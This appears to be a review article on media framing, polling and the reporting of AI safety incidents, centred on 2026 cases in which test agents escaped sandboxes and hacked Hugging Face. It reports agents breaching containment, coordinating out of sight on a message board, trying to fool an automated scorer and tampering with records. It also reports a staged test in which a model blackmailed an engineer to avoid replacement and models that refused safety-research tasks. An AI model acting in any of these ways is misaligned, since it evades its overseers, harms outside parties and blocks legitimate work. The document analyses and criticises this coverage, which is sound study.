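# Public opinion and media framing of AI safety incidents, and public readiness for advanced AI

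## What counts as an AI incident, a news frame and public opinion

Public opinion on AI safety is what people outside the field believe about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), how much those dangers matter to them and what they want done. Few people see an AI system go seriously wrong. They hear about it afterwards from a company statement, a news story or a post shared by a friend, and at each step someone has chosen what to mention and what to call it. Communication scholars study the coverage, risk researchers study why some dangers cause wide concern and others don't, and pollsters measure the resulting views. This research is also relevant to how prepared people are for more capable AI, meaning whether they have the knowledge, habits, institutions and agreed policies that would limit the harm.

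Most of the evidence comes from rich countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. Roughly 75% went only to people in the Global North and under 10% only to people in the Global South. The United States alone accounted for 31%. People in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons, so American findings may not hold elsewhere.

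### Harm in use, spilled tests and staged tests

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system acts harmfully, or outside its instructions or permitted limits, in real use or in a test. The definition is broad, and headlines often group together events that differ greatly as evidence of everyday danger.

The clearest AI incidents are those that cause harm in real use. For example, a helpline chatbot gave people with eating disorders dangerous advice to diet while they were using it as intended. The case is one of 962 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures that *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed.

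A test can also affect people and systems outside it. Developers usually run risky tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI reached the internet in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test at the institute that same month in which AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction) acted against real people and organisations. Both tests affected outsiders, so they shouldn't be dismissed as mere lab results. But the testers had deliberately loosened the safeguards, so the episodes are a poor guide to how a customer's chatbot will behave.

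In a staged test, researchers give a model a job in an invented situation, where nothing real is at stake, and watch for bad behaviour. The UK institute did this with four leading models, which worked as coding assistants in an AI lab and had the chance to sabotage safety research. The testers confirmed no sabotage, though two of Anthropic's Claude models often refused the safety tasks, citing concerns such as the direction of the research. Tests like this are useful because they look for problems before anyone is hurt. But the testers choose the circumstances, often to bring out the worst behaviour, so the rate of misbehaviour in a staged test is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

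Official definitions are narrower. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an "AI incident" only if it caused actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard". By that standard, the helpline chatbot is an incident and the Hugging Face break-in probably is too, while the staged test is at most evidence of a hazard. The AI Incident Database has a looser rule, which covers any "alleged harm or near harm" involving an AI system. Two people can therefore give very different counts of last year's AI incidents without either getting a fact wrong.

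### How a frame works

Anyone who reports an incident has to leave most of it out. Communication scholars call the resulting selection and wording a frame. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), now the standard account, a writer can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. The problem was a civil war abroad, the cause was communist rebels, the judgement was that they were atheist aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A text need not include all four elements, and a single sentence can include several.

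Two editors could frame the same AI incident differently. Suppose an online pharmacy sets an AI agent to work through a backlog of 4,000 customer complaints. The agent has permission to delete records, nobody at the firm has tested it, and it clears the backlog by deleting the complaints unread. One editor might write the headline "Rogue AI agent wipes 4,000 complaints to hit its target", while another might write "Pharmacy let untested AI delete 4,000 complaints".

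| | "Rogue AI agent wipes 4,000 complaints to hit its target" | "Pharmacy let untested AI delete 4,000 complaints" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Software that slips out of its orders | A firm that was careless with customers' records |
| Cause | The model's behaviour | The decision to grant delete rights without a test |
| Moral judgement | The agent cheated | The firm was negligent |
| Remedy | Models that people can control better, or fewer of them | Liability, audits, tighter permissions |

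Both headlines are defensible. "Rogue agent" is the news media's phrase for an AI agent that takes actions nobody authorised, and it implies nothing about consciousness or intent. "To hit its target" nearly attributes a motive to the software. Researchers call this anthropomorphic language, meaning wording that describes an AI system as if it had human thoughts, wishes or feelings. Neither headline mentions a remedy, but most readers will infer one from the cause it gives. The first headline leaves out that the firm had skipped testing, and Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as anything in the text.

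The best-known evidence that wording can change people's choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers instead described that option as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

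That is a swing of 50 percentage points with no change in the facts. I think most framing researchers would agree that it would be a mistake to expect a similar swing from news coverage.

The two versions of the disease problem contain identical information, whereas the two pharmacy headlines report different facts. Readers also bring their own views to a news story, and Entman himself notes that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone who read it.

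### From one event to a public worry

Framing concerns how people understand an issue, while agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues they consider important. The idea of agenda-setting goes back to a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) applies it to AI, arguing that coverage has particular influence on opinion about new technologies. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites studies in which media exposure affected how people ranked regulatory issues, and others in which public attitudes to a new technology came to "mirror the news media's stance". But journalists also write about what already worries their readers, so a match between coverage and opinion doesn't show which came first.

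*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives a broader account of why events that experts rate as minor sometimes set off huge public reactions. Borrowing from electronics, it describes news of a risk as a signal that passes through "stations" on its way to the public: the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, and people's friends and co-workers. People at each station filter and interpret the signal, then pass on a version that may be stronger or weaker than the one they received.

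Kasperson and colleagues' main example of public reaction amplifying a risk is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's operator, brought stricter regulation and hardened opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world also began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks. Those are the riskiest phases of running a reactor, so the reaction may have added some physical danger. The public can also underreact to risks. Kasperson and colleagues point to indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented dangers that drew rather little concern.

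The amount of information, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it calls to mind all affect how likely enlargement is. The event also has "signal value", which depends on what people think it reveals about future risk. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm them far more if they take it as a sign that nobody is in control and worse is coming. AI seems to be such a system. If so, a staged test that harmed nobody could worry people more than a familiar kind of accident that did cause harm. This is a prediction from the framework and would need testing.

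Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, and they thought strong public reactions sometimes corrected technical assessments that had counted only deaths and damage. Critics have replied that the framework still treats the expert's estimate as the correct one. Others complain that nobody can test it. In their review of the field, *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) call it a framework rather than a theory. They add social media to the list of stations and cite an experiment in which messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people.

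The framework is most useful when researchers track coverage and perception together. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how Frewer, Miles and Marsh did this for genetically modified food. Perceived risk rose with media attention and seemed to fall with it, but people's view of the benefits stayed depressed for at least a year. For AI, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, gave 491 people a description of a health chatbot that stressed either its risks or its benefits. Those who read about risks saw more risk, but on average they did not differ in their attitude to using the chatbot or their intention to use it. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show whether the warnings raised perceived risk or the praise lowered it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that alarm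 automatically changes behaviour.

### What a poll measures

Pollsters estimate the views of millions of people by asking a thousand or so. This works best with a probability sample, which researchers draw at random from the whole population so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys they could classify used probability samples. Another 39% used online samples with quotas or weights to make them resemble the population, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. Many online polls rely on opt-in panels, which people volunteer to join. Weighting can give such a panel the right mix of ages and regions, but it can't guarantee that the volunteers think like everybody else.

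With a random sample, pollsters can work out how far chance alone might have thrown the result off. For 1,000 people and an answer that half of them give, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true figure. So if 50% of respondents want stricter AI rules, the poll is compatible with a true figure from about 47% to 53%. The margin is wider for subgroups. If 250 of the 1,000 respondents are under 30, the margin for that group is about 6.2 points, and a headline about what "young people" think may have little evidence behind it.

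The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not problems with the questions. The wording of a question is itself a frame. Entman cites American research on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Earlier questions can also affect later answers. For example, a poll that opens with ten questions about AI disasters will probably find more worry in answers to the next question.

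Surveys are also subject to agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents to say yes whatever the question. Dreksler and colleagues report a finding by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that 4–7% of people in online opt-in polls gave bogus answers that leaned consistently positive. Such answers hardly matter when 60% of respondents agree with a statement, but could account for the whole result when only 6% do. Other people answer because they don't like to admit ignorance. In 2022, 12% of respondents told the pollster Ipsos that they knew a great deal or a fair amount about a political candidate whom Ipsos had made up. A "don't know" option gives such people an alternative, but only 11% of the survey questions in the database included one.

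Even a sound poll is easy to misreport. Dreksler and colleagues use a British government survey as a warning. In that survey, 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% thought it had more risks than benefits, and 14% thought the reverse. A journalist could accurately write that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but this would leave out the largest group.

People can also hold a view on AI without caring much about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, so a question about AI alone can't measure it. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster they favour strict AI regulation and then vote on the cost of housing. To measure salience, pollsters have to get people to compare AI with other issues, for instance by asking them to name the most important problem facing the country. Dreksler and colleagues caution that concern about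 AI does not by itself show how anyone will vote or behave, and they cite research in which people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications than to support them as policy.

### Why counting posts or headlines is no substitute

Polls are slow and cost money, while anyone with the right software can count millions of social media posts. One analysis that Dreksler and colleagues cite covered almost 7 million posts and found that talk about OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to evenly split in 2023, with slightly more negative than positive in most quarters. The margin of error from the formula above, about 0.04 points for 7 million posts, is meaningless here because the posts were not a random sample. People who post about AI differ from people who don't, one person can post many times, and some users join a debate about risk mainly to promote themselves.

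Headline counts have a different problem, since they reflect editors' decisions. Kasperson and colleagues noted in 1988 that the media give disproportionate space to rare or dramatic risks. The AI Incident Database has the same bias because its editors build it from published reports, and Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. An incident in the database may have one report or as many as 58, so counting reports instead of incidents would give some events up to 58 times the weight of others, regardless of the harm each did.

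Entman objected that sorting the items into positive and negative still treats every phrase as equally influential, when a reader may remember one vivid headline and forget twenty dull ones. Counts can show what people had the chance to read and how that changed from month to month. It is much less clear how the coverage affected anyone's sense of risk. The 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues found that researchers had put more effort into measuring coverage than into explaining its influence.

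## How the 2026 escape incidents were disclosed and reported

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, and the public learned the details in stages over six weeks. Later disclosures corrected earlier ones on who had noticed the attack, how many agents took part and what they were after. People kept using the phrases "went rogue" and "Skynet Day", which date from the first week, when outsiders knew least about the attack.

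### An attack by an unknown AI

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company reported that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys that Hugging Face's services use). Staff had found no tampering with the site's public models. They had reported the attack to law enforcement and were still checking whether it had affected customers' data.

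Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack. Its staff said it could have been a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. They also said that when they asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack logs, safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking, so they used a Chinese open model instead.

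Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) followed on 20 July, and its headline kept close to the notice. The incident was then being covered as a crime with no suspect, so nobody had reason to write about a company losing control of its product.

### OpenAI names its own models

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and a more capable unreleased model. The models were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model must exploit software flaws. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters that guard its public products. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and looked for test solutions at Hugging Face.

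In the statement, the models are the subject of almost every verb about the break-in, such as "identified", "inferred" and "searched", while OpenAI is the subject of the verbs about investigation, disclosure and repair. In Entman's terms, OpenAI defines the problem as how capable the models have become and attributes the break-in to their being "hyperfocused" on the test. Its remedy is stronger safeguards and wider use of its models by people who defend computer systems. OpenAI disclosed the loosened safeguards but presented them as a normal feature of the test.

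Reporters added the word "rogue", which does not appear in the statement, and several attributed it to OpenAI. The German broadcaster DW ran the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and the news agency AP ran a similar one, *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* presented the phrase as a confession and added that the agent "ran amok". *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, from the American public radio network NPR, made it sound like an excuse.

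Other newsrooms reported the same statement differently. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) had the plainest headline, though it was wrong to attribute the breach to a single model. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported in the business magazine Fortune that the models had broken out to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had used the word "cheat" itself, but Fortune added "secretly".

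### Five weeks of corrections

Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement a day later. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) combined details from both. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on four other services. The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to sell and had since shut down.

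Some of the early reporting needed correcting. After reports that the agents had also accessed the systems of Modal, a cloud computing company, Hugging Face amended its account to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. The agents had got into an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers was running. One of Forlini's subheadings, "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", also looks wrong in hindsight. It was based on the agent's fairly cautious behavior, such as running destructive commands only as simulations.

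A month later OpenAI published extracts from the agents' "chain of thought", the text a model generates as it works through a problem. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and then called this "arguably unauthorized". Others wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to join it. The extracts show that at least some agents recognized the hack in their written reasoning, however much or little such text reveals about a model's inner workings.

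On 5 August, two OpenAI employees told an audience at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, that agents meant to work in isolation had been leaving messages for one another since May. The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and outside investigators published a 91-page one. The investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

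Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent here is a single run of a model on a single task, so these were largely copies of the same software. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to the internal prototype.

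The investigators also corrected the reported motive. In July an expert had told NPR that the agent broke into "the teacher's house" to steal the answer key. But the agents had worked out how to generate a correct answer for any task within about four hours of setting up the board. They held back because, after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they guessed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the approved way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

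"Stealing the answers" is more incomplete than false, though. Greenblatt lists the search for specific solutions among the agents' lesser reasons, but OpenAI's account from the same date names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The 198 of 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

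The August reports most strongly criticized OpenAI's supervision. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the board, and testing resumed before the people in charge understood what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, highlighted that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert came two days later, and on 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to itself.

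OpenAI's July statement said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public. Kahn and Forlini's first-day story reported that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face to disclose it.

The independent report has limits. OpenAI chose the dates and questions and could remove non-public information. The investigators spent six days at its offices and relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credit. They also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stood by their conclusions. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the company's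 own inquiry. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents involved in the incidents did, but most of what the public knows about OpenAI's failures comes from OpenAI.

Most headlines featured the number of agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that 700 agents had attacked over six days "instead of one or two". Earlier stories had mentioned two models, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents from its models for this test, so part of the increase comes from counting agents instead of models. Hugging Face had already mentioned more than 17,000 logged events in its July notice. Six days is roughly the period the investigators examined, and they date the start of the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 July.

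The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticised a retelling of the incidents that described the agents as civilisations, called the end of a run a "death" and compared one coordinating agent to Alexander the Great. The investigators may have made such descriptions easier by writing of "sacrificial" agents and a "collective". Some of those words came from the agents' messages.

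### "Went rogue" and "Skynet Day"

Experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word, partly because they meant different things by it. Scientific American, which had earlier written of an agent running amok, quoted both sides in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the term, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour that strayed far beyond what OpenAI had intended, and pointed out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

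*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), an explainer from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that computer scientists use "rogue" in a similar way. Stuart Russell of Berkeley applies the word to agents that take actions their instructions did not specify. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon thinks agents can go rogue for various reasons, but "sentience is not one of them".

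The evidence from August fits Hobbhahn's narrow sense of "rogue". OpenAI had told the agents to exploit the test software but had never told them to leave the sandbox, contact one another or attack a third party. Woodward's version leaves out that some agents wrote in their logs that the attack was outside the task. But a headline has no room for the narrow definition, and in ordinary English a rogue is a dishonest person. A reader who sees that an AI "went rogue" could reasonably think the software had turned against its owners.

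Critics were more worried about what the word hides. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University quoted in Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, attributed the failure to people, who had built a test that rewarded reaching the objective, relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, objected to the whole vocabulary, in which models "escape" like prisoners and "hallucinate" when they simply get things wrong. Ahmed argued that the more independent models sound, the less anyone asks about the company, and called this "accountability laundering", a phrase borrowed from the researcher Kate Crawford.

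*James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an AP article that Fortune ran on 26 July, presented "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026 but quoted nobody who used the term. The date is odd because the attack had ended on 13 July and OpenAI had admitted responsibility on 21 July. 22 July was only the day when much of the coverage appeared.

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is a military computer network that becomes self-aware, sees humanity as a threat and starts a nuclear war. OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test. Greenblatt reports that even when they tampered with their own records, they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, since their target was the automated scorer. The comparison is accurate in one respect, because the software acted in ways its makers had not intended and did not notice for days. Kellman and Bahr themselves told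 readers that Skynet "is not at hand", though only well below the headline.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected the views of critics who argued within days that the announcement benefited OpenAI. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, thought the "rogue" framing let the company avoid admitting that it had botched an experiment. He called the announcement "very good storytelling" and suspected that journalists on deadline would repeat it. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and hacker, said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not a marketing team. Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, said both companies came out looking great, because OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible and Hugging Face could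 promote open AI.

Parts of OpenAI's statement support this. Its title begins "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner", it includes a chart of how capable the company's models have become, and it invites security teams to apply for access to them. Klingebiel was too quick to blame the company for the word "rogue", which came from newsrooms, though the grammar of the statement had already presented the models as the culprits.

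The columnist Casey Newton answered the sceptics in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, where he disclosed that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He called the stunt theory ridiculous, arguing that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked a partner company, and that OpenAI had not noticed for days. He considered it slightly more plausible that OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of an uncontrollable model that might attack other companies.

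Hugging Face announced the breach and went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and outside investigators later examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. This sequence of events contradicts the idea that OpenAI staged the attack. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time on its inquiry, worth between $4 million and $15 million, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of that computing may have come out of its existing research budget. Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and 14 colleagues told it to preserve its records.

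Hutchins never claimed that the breach was fake, so none of this addresses his criticism. He told Straight Arrow that the disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and that the real story was recklessness. He accused OpenAI of reducing guardrails, using poor sandboxes and failing to watch its models closely. OpenAI's August account supports much of this. The company acknowledged that it had reduced safeguards and that the monitors it used on much of its other work were not running on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It defended the sandbox, however, writing that it had tested and validated the design and that the agents had got through using previously unknown flaws.

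"Reckless" may still be too strong a word for the decision to run such a test at all. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security specialist at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had tested models this way for years, but that the models' ability had changed. He also thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. In August, after its July account had already made headlines, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", which is much closer to the admission Klingebiel had found missing in July.

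### Different failures under one name

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs it found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

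AISI said that no model had escaped from a sandbox. It had deliberately left internet access open and had not told the agents to stay away from real people. It faulted itself for lacking a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

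The headline of Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) was fair. The subheading of *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) described the models as going "rogue" and attributed this to the institute, whose post had used the word "unsanctioned". Coverage in July had treated OpenAI the same way.

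In August, AISI could not tell to what extent the agent had believed the situation was fictional. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published on 23 October, returned to the question. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although when testers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The result weakens the most reassuring explanation, that the agent would have stopped if it had known the people were real.

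In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' systems on three occasions, which it found by searching its past tests after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation, but the test was connected to the internet by mistake. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued, in remarks that Ahmed quotes, that these agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic was more critical of its models. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that Claude showed "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

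The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gathered the cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute into one story on 10 August, in which models "ventured outside their test arenas". That phrase describes only OpenAI's case well. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to grouping the cases together. He thought they shared only that nobody was watching properly, which is a human failure that the word "rogue" does not suggest.

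In the April case of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had put the model in a sandbox and told it to try to escape and get a message to the researcher running the test. It succeeded, and the researcher received an email. Some headlines reported the escape without mentioning the instruction. Kahn and Forlini's July story also omitted it, describing a model that had gained internet access "it was not supposed to have". According to Anthropic's system card (the safety report a company publishes alongside a model), the model also posted details of its method on a few obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The posting was more worrying than the escape but made a less striking headline.

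| Case | Internet access | What testers asked for | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Blocked, but agents got round it | Exploit the test software | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | Open by mistake | Hacking tasks in a supposed simulation | Access to three organisations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open on purpose | Solve a hacking challenge | 19 unsanctioned actions, no harm found |
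| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted | Escape and message a researcher | An email and some unrequested posts |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not relevant | Act as an assistant at an invented firm | None |

### The blackmail test of 2025

The last case in the table dates from May 2025 and involved no escape, but it set a pattern for the coverage of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with a system card that described a staged test. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that a newer AI would soon replace it. Other emails revealed that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values.

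The technology site TechCrunch ran the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both describe the behaviour accurately, and the 84% blackmail rate is high, but the threat of replacement and the affair were fictional. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. According to the system card, the model strongly preferred ethical options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had more choices. Anthropic judged extreme actions such as blackmail rare and hard to provoke, though more common than in its earlier models. The 84% rate therefore applies to one contrived situation, but a reader of either headline could easily have thought the model blackmailed people regularly.

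When Anthropic returned to the test in 2026, it believed the blackmail originated in internet text about AI that goes bad, which the model had absorbed in training. Futurism's *Blame Game* reported this with some scorn, accusing the company of blaming humanity at large for its own product. That objection is fair about responsibility, since Anthropic chose the training data, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about the cause.

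### What headlines alone would have taught

A person who read only headlines in the summer of 2026 would have correctly understood the central event, which was that OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company without any human telling them to. By mid-August, they would also have known that OpenAI was not the only organisation with a problem.

The same reader would probably have thought that OpenAI had called its own models rogue, that the agents had broken in simply to steal answers, and that all of these cases were escapes. They might also have worried about the chatbot on their phone, although most of the attack came from a prototype that no customer had used, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce this tendency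 more than a hundredfold.

The largest gap in the early coverage was the role of OpenAI's staff. They had decided which safeguards to switch off, had left these tests without the monitoring they used elsewhere, and had seen warning signs seven weeks before Hugging Face announced a break-in. Little of this was public in July, so the first headlines could not have included it. OpenAI disclosed it on 26 August, after many readers had seen five weeks of stories about a rogue AI.

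## Which AI risks the news covers and how it frames them

To learn what the news usually tells people about AI, researchers collect thousands of stories and count them by the type of harm they describe. The results depend heavily on what they count. By one measure, incidents and hazards make up 1–3% of AI news, while by another, about 40% of AI articles mention some harm.

### The OECD's count of harm stories

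The OECD runs the largest database that tracks AI harm through the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label the individual articles, and if most of these labels differ from the event's label, the event's label changes. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the monitor already has an entry on the same case.

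The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news stories about AI incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media (fake images, audio and video), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares grew, some shrank and others fluctuated. A theme whose share shrank may still have more stories than before if total coverage grew.

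Risk stories as a whole can also increase while their share of AI news falls. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 16,100 entries by the end of June 2026, and the OECD notes on the site that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In January, an OECD team (2026) told a conference in Singapore that the share was stable. Either way, the rest of AI news grew at least as fast. Suppose risk stories rise from 10 to 15 a day while all AI events rise from 1,000 to 1,600. Readers would see 50% more risk stories, but the share would fall from 1% to 0.94%. The range of 1–3% comes from the OECD's description of the monitor, which gives its daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

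The labels also contain errors. Among 16 entries from 28 and 29 June 2026, at least three describe systems meant to prevent harm. One covers a camera system that helps lifeguards in German swimming pools spot people in trouble. The model labelled it a hazard, partly because its use "could plausibly lead to preventing harm". The summaries can also repeat the press's vocabulary. The OECD's entry on the Hugging Face break-in is titled *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, and it misdates the attack to 22 July.

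The AI Incident Database has clearer figures for particular harms. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that entries about malicious use of AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Entries about how people interact with AI, including delusions that chatbots encouraged, rose in 2025, while those about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. A language model sorted the entries into these categories, and researchers had not fully validated the results.

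Agents that break out of tests are a small part of this record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 109 entries that the database added between February and April 2026. The largest group was 22 entries about scams and consumer fraud using fake media. Seven involved AI agents or workflow tools that malfunctioned, including one that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

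### Six countries and seven kinds of risk

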